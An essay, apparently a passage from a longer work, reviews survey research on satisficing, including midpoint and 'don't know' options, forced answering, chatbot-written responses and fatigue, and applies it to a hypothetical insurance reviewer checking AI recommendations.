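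These studies and Krosnick's disagree partly because they asked about different subjects. Most Swedes had some basis for a view on nuclear power, but many Americans had little basis for one on the estate tax. The insurer should therefore expect the effect of removing "other" to vary by file. It might produce a real judgment in a file about a kitchen ceiling but an invented one in a file about a yacht.

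### What the middle of a scale can mean

Middle options need separate treatment because a person can choose the middle after careful thought. It is the accurate answer for someone who finds the cases for and against a policy equally strong. In Roberts and colleagues' review, only about a third of the articles on middle options linked them to satisficing.

In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000) found that offering a midpoint made answers more reliable by reducing random error in a 1992 European survey about science and technology. It did not affect validity, meaning how well the answers measured the attitudes they were supposed to measure. If midpoints mainly served as an easy way out, removing them should have improved the data. One explanation for the result is that people with moderate views pick a side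 at random when they have no middle to choose.

Wang and Krosnick (2020), in *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity*, reached a similar conclusion from six telephone surveys. Omitting the middle option made the data worse when that option meant "about equally" or "fair". Omitting it never helped on a variety of questions with scales running from none of something to a lot of it, as the reviewer's confidence scale does.

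These results make it unlikely that midpoints attract mostly lazy people, but midpoints may still attract people who have no opinion. "Neither agree nor disagree" is literally true of a person who has never thought about the statement. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) measured how often people choose the midpoint because they have no opinion. Interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions about obscure issues. They then asked anyone who chose the midpoint whether they had no real opinion or an opinion "right in the middle".

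| Subject of the question | No opinion | Truly in the middle | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's performance | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Importance of nanotechnology to Britain | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Sturgis and colleagues think these people were saving face. Among those without an opinion, the ones who hid this by choosing the midpoint tended to report more interest in politics or science than the ones who openly said "don't know" (on nanotechnology, the difference narrowly missed significance). People who say they are interested in politics have more reason to be embarrassed by their ignorance, whereas satisficing theory would predict less effort from uninterested people.

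Sturgis and colleagues tested whether respondents chose the midpoint only because the printed card did not list "don't know". They repeated two of the questions with a fresh sample and added "don't know" to half the cards. The midpoint remained as popular as before, and just as many people without opinions chose it.

Their follow-up question had a weakness because its first answer option, "I don't really have an opinion," was easy to give. Someone who could have formed a view but did not want to might have chosen the midpoint and then this answer for the same reason. The researchers also deliberately picked obscure issues, so the percentages would probably be lower for familiar ones.

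An online experiment at an Austrian university had a different result. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, asked 1,282 students to rate 20 items about student politics, and randomly varied whether they could choose a midpoint, "don't know", both or neither. Students chose the midpoint for an average of 7.09 items when "don't know" was unavailable and 3.95 when it was available. The drop was larger among students who had not voted in student elections and so presumably knew less. Adding a midpoint made almost no difference to how often students chose "don't know".

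The British respondents were talking to an interviewer, while the Austrian students were alone with a screen and had nobody to impress. The midpoint on the British cards was labelled "neither agree nor disagree" or something similar, but the students saw an unlabelled point or a face symbol. The reviewer's 4 is also an unlabelled point on a screen, so she may behave more like the students and switch from the midpoint to an honest "can't judge" if the form offers one. She may be less willing to do so if a supervisor reads her entries and she wants to make a good impression.

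A person with no view on nanotechnology can truthfully rate it neither important nor unimportant to her. On a confidence scale, the midpoint of 4 means moderately sure, so a reviewer who has no idea whether a claim should be paid ought to enter a 1. But a 1 is conspicuous, and if the insurer sends every file rated 3 or lower to a second reader, 4 is the lowest rating that avoids this check.

### Removing the exits

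The satisficing model predicts that users who are unwilling to judge will choose "other", "not applicable" or a confidence of 4. These answers should become more common late in the day, even on files of equal difficulty. A high overall rate would be much weaker evidence of satisficing, because the list may lack the right reason. On the ceiling claim, for example, "other" might have been more accurate than "cause of loss misclassified". Hospital software gives clinicians the same choice between a listed reason and "other" when they dismiss an alert.

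An insurer that sees "other" on a fifth of its files may want to delete it. That would turn some of those entries into real judgments and others into inventions, with nothing in the records to distinguish them. Let r be the share that become real judgments, b the value of each one, and c the harm done by each invention. Deleting the exit is worthwhile if r × b > (1 − r) × c, or equivalently if

r > c / (b + c)

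If an invented reason does three times as much harm as a real one does good, more than three-quarters of the new entries must be real for them to do more good than harm overall. A pollster can accept a lower share of real entries than the insurer can, because a pollster needs only averages.

The insurer can estimate r with a split-ballot experiment. Suppose it hides "other" on a random 600 of 1,200 files and asks senior staff to check the reasons. Where "other" is available, reviewers use it on 120 files and give a specific reason on 480, of which 432 are right. Where it is hidden, they give 600 specific reasons, of which 492 are right. If hiding "other" did not affect files where reviewers would have given a specific reason anyway, it added 120 specific reasons, 60 of them right. Random guessing among eight reasons would have got only about 15 right, so roughly half the new entries came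 from real judgment. By the formula, the insurer should then delete "other" only if the benefit of a real reason is greater than the harm from an invented one.

A tool could also let people decline to answer but make declining slightly less convenient. *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé, 2016) compared several ways of doing this in an online panel. The survey lost the least information when it left out "don't know", let people skip questions, and followed each skip with a polite request to answer. People who had nothing to say could still skip, although a low number of blanks doesn't prove that the answers were good.

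When a reviewer picks "other", the claims tool could likewise ask once whether any listed reason comes close, then accept whatever she answers. But she will see this follow-up far more often than a survey respondent does, and may learn to avoid it by picking the top reason.

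## Written answers when the box must be filled

The text box is the only one of the reviewer's four fields that she can't fill in by clicking. A list of reasons reminds her of grounds she might have forgotten and supplies the wording. In the text box, she has to recall a ground unaided, decide how much to explain, and type it. If she types 40 words a minute, a 30-word explanation takes 45 seconds, or 45 minutes over 60 files.

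Survey respondents who don't want to write usually leave the box blank. Menold and Koerber, in *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, attribute the many blanks in open questions to the greater mental burden of answering them. A required field can't be left blank, so a reviewer who doesn't want to write has to type something or paste in someone else's words.

### How researchers score a written answer

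Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020), in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality*, scored answers from 29 web surveys on their length, the time people took to write them, and whether a reader could interpret them. Other researchers count the themes in an answer or separate meaningful answers from filler.

Length is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose three reviewers explain their decisions on the ceiling claim:

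| Explanation | Words | Facts from the file | Would fit most other claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plumber found burst joint, so sudden." | 6 | 1 | No |
| "After carefully reviewing all of the information available in the file, I have considered the recommendation and believe that the decision is appropriate in the circumstances of this claim." | 29 | 0 | Yes |
| "The plumber's report describes a burst joint, which suggests a sudden leak, although the brown rings in the photographs may indicate earlier moisture." | 23 | 2 | No |

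Only the shortest explanation gives a reason for a decision. The longest is filler. The third mentions the most evidence but leaves out which decision that evidence supports, and a chatbot with access to the file could have written it for a reviewer who never opened the plumber's report.

Human readers can spot filler fairly reliably. In *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys* (Sischka, 2017), two people sorted answers into meaningful and meaningless, and their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Finer judgments are harder. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two people rated how detailed each answer was, and their agreement on the same scale was only 0.47. An insurer could count empty explanations with some confidence, but it should be wary of ranking reviewers by how detailed their explanations are.

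### What compulsion does

Forcing people to answer may annoy them. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when someone restricts their freedom, and for their urge to regain it. A survey respondent can regain that freedom by quitting, lying or typing nonsense.

Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, looked for these reactions among 625 students at two German universities. They randomly assigned the students to one of three versions of a survey with about 100 questions on relationships and sex. Nobody learned that answers were compulsory until they tried to skip one.

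| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, with "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 219 | 205 | 201 |
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted answering dishonestly | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

The groups differed significantly in dishonesty, but not in quitting or attention. Students who could openly decline to answer were the most honest, and being allowed to leave an answer blank did not help nearly as much.

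Décieux and colleagues nevertheless concluded that forcing people to answer makes them quit. They focused on the 80 students in the forced group who tried to skip a question and saw an error message. Of these, 35 per cent quit, compared with 9 per cent of those who were free to skip or never tried to. This comparison is unfair because students who have lost interest are likely both to skip questions and to quit. In the free group, about 79 students skipped a question and 30 quit. If all 30 were among the 79, 38 per cent of the students who skipped quit even though they were not required to answer.

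Among the 80 students who had seen the error message, quitting rose by 7.5 percentage points, or six people, at an open question about what they would change in their partner. It rose slightly more at a question about venereal disease, so the students may have objected to the subject of the open question rather than to having to write.

Sischka describes an experiment in which 914 students again answered questions about relationships and sex. One random group was explicitly told that they had to answer every question, and the other that they could skip any. In answer to open questions, the forced group wrote an average of 54 characters, compared with 74 in the free group. Nearly all of the forced group's answers were meaningful, but 3.6 per cent were not, compared with 0.8 per cent in the free group. The size of this second effect is uncertain, because the odds of a meaningless answer could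 plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 29 times higher in the forced group.

The average length could have dropped even if no one wrote less than they would have voluntarily. Suppose 70 of every 100 students write an average of 74 characters whether or not an answer is required, and the other 30 write only when it is. In the group free to skip the question, the average is 74 if blanks are excluded. In the group required to answer, it falls to 54 if the reluctant students write about seven characters each, roughly the length of "no idea" (0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 7 ≈ 54). In that case, requiring an answer would have added 30 useless answers without making the other 70 worse.

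Forced students were also about one and a half times as likely to quit at any given point in the survey, though the plausible range is from almost no difference to about twice as likely. *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering* (Décieux, Mergener and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports more reactance in the forced group, but the difference was tiny, with a correlation of 0.08 between forcing and reactance. The average reactance score was 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few students were very angry. Forcing had no overall effect on how many students admitted lying.

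Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, apparently the journal version of this work, that reactance explains the damage. The evidence is correlational. The students rated their anger after finishing or quitting, so some who quit may have reported anger to justify leaving.

Décieux and colleagues' 2015 review of earlier studies suggests that the effect of forcing answers on quitting depends on what people lose by leaving. Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007), in *Forced-response in online surveys*, found that 64.1 per cent of students at the University of Vienna quit a survey that forced answers and 18.6 per cent quit one that did not force answers, though they did not assign the groups fully at random. Several studies of commercial panels, whose members earn points for finishing, found no effect on quitting. The reviewer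 loses her job if she quits, so any resentment she feels is more likely to affect her answers.

The two German experiments required answers to both closed and open questions, so neither can show what happens when only the text box is compulsory. The closed questions might already have irritated students before they reached an open one. The insurer could isolate the effect of a compulsory text box by making it optional on a random half of files and keeping the other three fields compulsory on all of them.

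### Better answers without compulsion

Survey researchers have tried gentler ways to get people to write. In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) varied the size of the answer box and the text around it in three surveys of American undergraduates. A larger box substantially improved the answers of students who responded late but did little for those who responded early. Explanations that drew attention to the length and quality of the answer improved both groups' answers.

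Late responders are presumably less willing, so a larger box may work by showing reluctant people how much the researcher expects. But it can also put people off. In Menold and Koerber's randomised experiment, more students left the box blank when it was large than when it was small. Adding a short motivating text got more students to answer, whatever the size of the box.

These findings are consistent if a large box gets fuller answers from people who decide to write but discourages others from starting. Reviewers can't leave a compulsory field blank, so a larger box might produce longer reasons from some and more filler from others. Adding a sentence that explains who will read the reason seems safer than enlarging the box, although a student reads that sentence once and a reviewer would see it 60 times a day.

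Researchers can also follow up a blank with a probe, which is a further question or reminder. Décieux and colleagues describe a study by Al Baghal and Lynn in which a probe immediately after a missed question worked much better than a reminder at the end of the questionnaire, and reduced blanks almost to the level of face-to-face interviews. De Leeuw and colleagues tested a polite request that worked in much the same way.

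A compulsory box needs a probe that responds to a thin answer instead of a missing one. Researchers have begun to build questionnaires around language models, as in *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), and such a model could write a probe to fit each answer. If the reviewer types "agree with assessment", the probe might be "Where does the plumber say the water came from?" She would have to consult the report or guess, and the insurer could check her answer against the file. A generic probe such as "Can you say more?" would be much less useful, because she could answer it with more filler.

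### Answers written by a chatbot

A reviewer can also meet any of these demands by having a chatbot write the answer. Estimates of how many survey respondents do this vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 2025) asked users of Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, whether they had ever used AI to answer open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin recorded copying and pasting in a survey about drones, which they ran on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Asher, Gold and colleagues (*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, 2026) looked for answers longer than the participant's keystrokes could have produced. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly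 Concentrated*, 2026) matched people's donated ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific users who said they had ever used AI on open questions | 34% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific participants whose typing suggested AI or other outside help | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific participants suspected of using AI in one survey | 8% |
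| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk participants suspected in the same survey | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a Prolific study | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Those users' submissions that involved ChatGPT | 1.0% |

The last two rows come from the same 408 people. They made 712,930 submissions, about 1,750 each, so someone who used ChatGPT only a few times counts towards the 68.4 per cent but hardly affects the 1 per cent. Of the 408, 21 made 64 per cent of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. The 1 per cent may be too low, because most of these people also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have.

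People also seem to underreport their use, or forget it. Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, of whom about 63 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 per cent of those weekly users had ever used it on a study, that would be at least 43 per cent of the whole sample. When asked directly, 11 per cent said they had, and a method that concealed individual answers raised the estimate only to 14 per cent. The people who donated their histories may have been unusually heavy users, but it is also easy to forget one use among 1,750 submissions.

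Some people use AI for reasons other than avoiding thought. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that people in Zhang and colleagues' survey most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when the instructions were unclear. If a reviewer works out why the leak was sudden and then asks a chatbot to tidy her sentence, she has still done the thinking the insurer wanted.

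Detectors struggle to identify human answers that a language model has polished. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) measured how often a detector would rate a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best existing detector for each of three surveys scored between 81 and 93 per cent on answers that a model had written from scratch, but the best scores fell to between 64 and 74 per cent on human answers that a model had only polished. An insurer using such a detector would therefore have trouble telling the careful reviewer's tidied sentence from one she had typed herself.

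Zhang and colleagues took three studies from before ChatGPT's release and compared the participants' answers with answers that language models wrote from scratch. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and sometimes more hostile. A survey that relied on the AI answers would understate how much people differ and how much some of them dislike each other.

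Xu and Malkin found a similar uniformity among actual respondents. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. The suspected AI answers were also more alike in meaning. On a reading comprehension question, 67 per cent of the people suspected of using AI answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. Judging answers by length or number of themes would therefore have favoured the group with worse comprehension.

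However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone in the comparison group came from Prolific. Some of these differences may therefore reflect who works on each platform rather than the use of a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence on variety because it doesn't depend on who chose to use AI.

If several claims reviewers used the same chatbot to write their explanations, they could submit nearly identical answers even if they disagreed about how to interpret brown rings on a ceiling. The insurer might mistake this similarity for agreement. It might make the same mistake if reviewers pasted in the explanation that came with the recommendation.

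When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk participants, the change mostly exposed a lack of effort. Of the responses, 29.4 per cent were poor, such as "yes" in answer to an open question or "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data. At least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI, and some appeared to have disabled the survey's tracking software.

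### Predictions for the text box

The satisficing model predicts that reviewers will fill in a compulsory text box on nearly every file, and that the extra entries will contain more filler, repeated phrases and pasted text than those they would have written voluntarily. It predicts the same for the typed reasons that hospital software requires from clinicians and for students' written justifications for accepting AI suggestions.

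It does not follow that the insurer would get fewer useful reasons. Suppose it makes the box optional on 600 files and compulsory on another 600, chosen at random:

| | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled | 180 | 600 |
| Useful reasons | 144 | 240 |
| Useful share of filled boxes | 80% | 40% |

Making the box compulsory halves the average quality of the reasons but produces 96 more useful ones. Reviewers had to write 420 more entries, and anyone reading the records has to sort through 324 more useless ones. The insurer would conclude that compulsion had failed if it looked only at the share of filled boxes that were useful, and would greatly overestimate its benefit if it looked only at how many boxes were filled.

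To decide which reasons are useful, the insurer could show a senior colleague each reason and ask which of four similar files it came from. Given "After carefully reviewing all of the information", she would pick the right file about 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Given "plumber found burst joint", she should do much better, unless several of the files involve burst joints. This test would not penalise a reviewer for writing a terse reason, or for using the same phrase on two claims if it was true of both.

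A chatbot's summary of the file would also pass, so the insurer would need other evidence of whether the reviewer had done the thinking herself. It could record whether she opened the plumber's report and occasionally ask her to explain a recent decision aloud without looking at the file.

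## Length, position and repetition

The insurance reviewer's fiftieth file of the day has the same four fields as her fifth, but she has now typed 49 reasons. She may be less motivated and type "agree with assessment" because it is quick. She may be less attentive and write a full sentence about the previous claim. She may also have learned that some answers bring extra questions and started to avoid those answers.

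### Separating position from content

If everyone answers a questionnaire in the same order, the last question differs from the first in both position and content, so researchers cannot tell which explains a worse answer. A claims queue can have the same problem. If the software puts complicated claims first and leaves routine ones for the afternoon, a reviewer's afternoon reasons may be short because there is little to explain.

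Having the software shuffle each day's files solves this, because a claim for a ruined ceiling is then as likely to come fifth as fiftieth. Over enough days, both positions get the same mix of claims, so a lasting difference between them must come from position or from something that changes with it, such as the time of day.

People who reach the late positions may also differ from those who don't. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers refused the planted dangerous command less often after 50 or more requests. Only testers with long sessions received that many, and they may have approved requests more readily from the start.

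*Some effects of position on opinion survey items* (Kraut, Wolfson and Rothenberg, 1975) reports an early workplace experiment in which two equivalent groups of employees, 284 and 281 people, received 46 opinion items in opposite orders. An item's position affected how extreme its answers were. However, reversing the list moves the first item 45 places and the 23rd only one, so the design is a weak test of position effects for items near the middle. Reversal also changes which questions come just before an item, and those can influence the answer. Using several random orders reduces both problems.

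### Interviews lasting two and a half hours

*Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) randomised the order of topics in interviews with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi. The interviews lasted about two and a half hours on average. Everyone first answered questions about their household and farm, then went through three groups of topics in one of six orders. The asset questions began after an average of 80 minutes in one order and 106 minutes in another.

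The researchers used only the differences in timing that the random order had caused. They could not simply compare people who reached a question early with people who reached it late, because the two groups may have had different amounts to report. For example, a family that grows several crops spends longer on the farming questions and reaches the later topics later, and it probably also has more to report.

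| What people reported | Average | Change per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transfers given to others | 0.33 | −64% |
| Number of transfers received | 0.28 | −27% |
| Number of purchases on credit | 0.37 | −26% |
| Share of listed household shocks experienced | 13% | −19% |
| Share of listed foods bought | 20% | −12% |
| Money spent on food | $16.22 | −25% |

The random order delayed topics by at most about half an hour, so the changes the experiment produced were roughly half the size shown in the table. Several other answers, including those about farm tools and loans, did not clearly change.

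The first three rows come from open-ended questions, where people recalled each item themselves, and the next two come from fixed lists that the interviewer read out. Answers declined more on the open-ended questions. If the format caused this difference, the reviewer's answers should decline more in her text box than in her list of reasons. But Jeong and colleagues did not assign the formats at random, so the difference may come from the topics instead. The interviewers were also getting tired, and the experiment could not separate their fatigue from the respondents'. The reviewer has no interviewer, so part of the decline might not apply to her.

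Other randomised experiments have mostly found declines too. *Are we done yet?* (Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia, 2021) varied the order in which people in rural Ghana described each household member's work. Moving a person back one place reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2 per cent, and the average loss was 7.9 per cent. Jeong and colleagues describe a telephone experiment in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8 to 17 per cent. They also cite a study of farmers in western Kenya by Laajaj and Macours, which randomised the order of skill tests and questions and found no effect of time.

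### Learning which answers bring more questions

In household surveys like the one in Ghana, each activity a person reports leads to follow-up questions. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, points out that a tired or bored respondent might therefore report fewer activities to finish sooner. In the Liberian and Malawian interviews, respondents had to answer five more questions about each transfer they reported receiving, so someone who reported three had 15 more questions to answer than someone who reported none.

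A respondent has to discover this rule before she can exploit it. In a first interview, she may therefore report everything at the start and less once she has learned the rule, even if she isn't tired.

Jeong and colleagues tried to separate learning from tiredness using shorter telephone surveys. They called 780 of the same respondents every two months for 30 to 40 minutes, and randomised the order of topics only from about the eighth call in Liberia and the eleventh in Malawi. By then people should have known which answers brought more questions. If they were deliberately avoiding those questions, they should have done so from the start of each call, and their answers should not have declined as the call went on. But answers about food and other everyday purchases still declined, which suggested that mental strain was at least partly responsible.

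This argument has a gap, because a respondent who knows the rule may not use it until she is tired. Jeong and colleagues also found evidence against its conclusion. Tiredness that mainly affects memory should most affect answers about things that are easy to forget, but the amounts people reported declined for memorable things too. They concluded that both explanations might apply.

The insurer could test more directly whether reviewers learn to avoid extra work. If "disagree" opens two extra fields, the insurer could make "agree" open two equally tedious fields for a random half of its reviewers, so that neither answer saved them work. If disagreement gradually fell over the first few weeks only among the other reviewers, they would probably have learned to avoid the extra fields. If disagreement fell equally in both groups every afternoon, tiredness would be a better explanation.

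### Faster, shorter and more uniform answers

Web surveys are closer to the reviewer's situation in that she, too, works alone at a screen. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and randomized the order of its question blocks. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished. Later in the questionnaire, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and varied their ratings less in grids.

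Speed is the weakest of these signs of carelessness. The reviewer may take 40 seconds over the fields on her fifth file and 20 on her fiftieth because she has learned where everything is and what her ratings mean. Practice might also make her written reasons more concise. It seems less likely to make her ratings of different things more alike, so the more uniform ratings are better evidence of declining effort.

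People also seem to give up on questions more often. Revilla and Höhne (2020) cite research by Deutskens and colleagues in which longer online surveys had more "don't know" answers and more dropouts. Similarly, in the household interviews that Krosnick and colleagues analysed, people chose "no opinion" more often towards the end. The reviewer can't quit, so she may choose "other" instead.

A group's answers can get worse on average because a few people stop trying altogether or because most people become slightly less careful. To tell which has happened, researchers need to follow each person through the questionnaire. Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will the questions ever end?*, examining increases in careless answering within the same person. The insurer can likewise compare each reviewer's late entries with her early ones.

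Some studies have found little or no harm from length or position. Carp (1974) asked people aged 65 and over the same evaluative question early and late in an interview, with the options in the same order both times, and found no difference in their answers. She had also found that whichever end of a rating scale came first attracted more answers. If tiredness had strengthened that preference, the late answers should have shifted towards the first option. But this tested only one way answers can get worse, and anyone who heard the question twice could have repeated their first answer from memory.

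*Surely Shorter is Better?* compared a 50-minute questionnaire with a 35-minute version in Austria in 2021. Response rates differed only slightly, and answer quality apparently did not differ much either. But an average over a whole questionnaire can hide a decline in quality. Suppose 5 per cent of answers contain errors in the first 35 minutes and 15 per cent do after that. The error rate is then 5 per cent for the short version and only 8 per cent for the long one (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15), even though it tripled in the last 15 minutes.

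Whether people know the length in advance also matters. Sandelin (2022) notes that several studies found no link between a web survey's length and participation when people had not been told how long it would take. The reviewer knows each morning that she has 60 files to review, and may ration her effort from the start. If she does, even her fifth reason will be shorter than on a day with ten files, and comparing early entries with late ones will not reveal that loss.

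### Extending a rate of decline

The 2.2 per cent decline in Ghana could be applied to the reviewer in two ways. If her first reason of the month is 20 words long, each later reason could be 2.2 per cent shorter than the one before. Or each could be shorter by a fixed 0.44 words, which is 2.2 per cent of the original 20.

| File | 2.2% off the previous reason | 0.44 words off each time |
|---|---|---|
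| 5th | 18.3 words | 18.2 words |
| 20th | 13.1 words | 11.6 words |
| 50th | 6.7 words | −1.6 words |
| 1,200th, after 20 working days | Practically 0 | −508 words |

At the fifth file, the two calculations differ by only about a tenth of a word. By the fiftieth, one gives a short but possible length for a reason, while the other gives a negative number of words. People in Ghana were listing the members of a household, and those lists are too short to give much indication of which calculation to use for a queue of 60 files, though neither calculation makes sense over a month.

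Jeong and colleagues found that a straight line fit the decline in their interviews reasonably well. However, they shuffled only topics that came after about an hour and a half, so they could not tell whether answers had declined faster or slower before that.

Their telephone surveys show the risk of extrapolating even an hourly rate. They estimated that an extra hour would nearly halve the share of listed foods that people reported buying. But the calls took only 30 to 40 minutes, and the random order moved the food questions by only about 11 minutes, which at that rate would reduce the share by about 9 per cent. If the same linear decline continued through the reviewer's eight-hour day, the predicted share would fall below zero after just over two hours.

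Extending the rate across days also assumes that each session starts where the last one stopped. The telephone surveys suggest that it doesn't. After eight or more calls, people still reported buying about 22 per cent of the listed foods, close to the 20 per cent in the long interviews. If losses had accumulated from call to call, they would probably have reported far fewer. But they had two months to recover between calls, so the reviewer, who has only one night, may recover less.

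### Fatigue and habituation

A night's rest may not fully restore the quality of the reviewer's answers. Rest reverses fatigue, but the reviewer may also have habituated to the prompt, meaning that their response to it has weakened with repetition. That effect may remain after rest, because the text box is just as familiar the next morning.

The insurer could distinguish them by comparing early and late files in different weeks. These invented figures show the average number of words in a reviewer's reasons:

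| | Week 1, file 5 | Week 1, file 50 | Week 12, file 5 | Week 12, file 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue only | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Habituation only | 20 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

If fatigue were the only cause, her reasons would return to full length each morning. If habituation were the only cause, their length would hardly change during a day, but by the twelfth week even her morning reasons would be short. An insurer that compared only her morning and afternoon reasons would then miss the loss of more than half her words.

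There is less evidence on repetition over months than on fatigue in a single session. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes an interview study of people who had spent many months answering repeated questionnaires in daily life. They coped with the burden by answering quickly, and repetition led to more neutral answers. For the reviewer, this would mean quickly choosing 4 on the confidence scale. The study was small, but its participants' experience was closer to hers than a single long interview is.

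In contrast, Kraemer and colleagues found no overall change in satisficing when a German panel answered the same six questions in six waves over 14 months. That is reassuring about occasional repetition, but the reviewer sees her four questions more than six times before ten in the morning. Hospital records are a better comparison, because some clinicians see the same alert many times.

Practice could produce the same twelve-week pattern as habituation. In the first week, the reviewer might write "The plumber's report says that a joint under the bathroom floor burst, so I think the leak was sudden." By the twelfth, she might write "Burst joint in plumber's report, so sudden." The second is less than half as long but gives the same ground for the decision. The insurer needs to check whether a senior colleague can still match a short reason to the right file. If the colleague can, the reviewer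 has probably become more efficient.

### The fifth reason and the fiftieth

The satisficing model predicts that the reviewer's fiftieth written reason of the day will be shorter than her fifth and more similar to the reasons written around it. The insurer can test this by shuffling the files and comparing the first ten reasons of each day with the last ten, which gives 200 reasons in each group after 20 working days.

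It could measure how similar two consecutive reasons are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Burst joint in bathroom" and "Bicycle missing from garage" score 0, and two entries of "Agree with assessment" score 1. Similar claims will raise the score even if the reviewer is careful. After a storm, half the queue may be about roofs. Shuffling spreads those claims over the day, so they should raise the score equally in both groups.

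If the late reasons are shorter and more alike, she may be tired or hurrying to go home. The insurer could give her a half-hour break at a random time on some afternoons. If her next few reasons are longer and more specific than those she writes at the same time on other days, fatigue is the more likely cause. If the break makes no difference but her reasons improve on days when she has only 30 files to finish, she was probably hurrying.

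## Remedies tested in surveys

Blazek and Siegel (2023), in a review of prevention, point out that researchers have often reviewed ways to detect satisficing but have paid less attention to preventing it. A pollster can often discard a careless respondent's answers, but an insurer still has to decide the claim, so it gains more if the reviewer thinks carefully the first time.

A remedy can look effective without improving any answers. If the software warns a reviewer whenever she closes a file in under a minute, she may wait for the minute to pass and then make the same decision she would have made anyway. To rule this out, an experiment has to measure something other than the behaviour the remedy tells people to change, ideally whether their answers are correct.

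### Easier questions

In the studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, difficulty had a significant effect more often than ability or motivation did, so simplifying the question is a sensible place to start. The insurer could replace "agree or disagree" with an item-specific question.

Shortening the text is another possible remedy. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) randomly varied the length of question texts in an online panel of the German population. They checked whether people had read the instructions and found that attention was closely linked to text length. If reviewers behave the same way, they will read a 40-word explanation of an AI recommendation more reliably than a 300-word one.

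Shortening an explanation asks nothing extra of the reviewer, so it gives her no reason to fake effort. But a 40-word explanation may leave out the burst joint, and however it is worded, she still has to judge whether the burst joint or the brown rings are better evidence. Simplification makes it easier for her to get to that question, but she can still decline to answer it.

### Pledges, messages and payment

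In the 1970s, the survey researcher Charles Cannell and his colleagues began asking people in face-to-face interviews to sign a statement committing them to thoughtful answers. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports that this generally improved the data. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues tested an online version in 2010.

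Conrad and colleagues asked a random half of 2,565 people to commit to reading each question carefully and thinking before answering. They could click "yes" or say they would take part anyway, and 99 per cent clicked "yes". The other half saw a thank-you note of the same length. On seven arithmetic questions, people asked to commit averaged 2.0 answers too fast for them to have read the question, compared with 2.4 in the other group. Among college graduates, 38.8 per cent of those asked to commit got at least six answers right, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. Less educated people did not improve significantly.

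Other experiments with pledges have been less encouraging. Revilla (2013), in *Impact of formulating a careful introduction and ask respondents to commit themselves*, randomly assigned 1,621 members of a Spanish panel to three groups. One saw the usual brief introduction, another a longer one about why careful answers mattered, and the third the longer introduction with a pledge.

The pledge group wrote an average of 497 characters across all the open questions, compared with 454 in the group with the usual introduction. When asked how to improve the survey, 8.8 per cent of the pledge group gave a nonsensical or irrelevant answer or said "don't know", compared with 13.2 per cent of the other group. But the pledge did not significantly reduce straightlining or failures on an attention check. Revilla suggests that it influenced people who were already making some effort but did not change how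 the worst respondents behaved.

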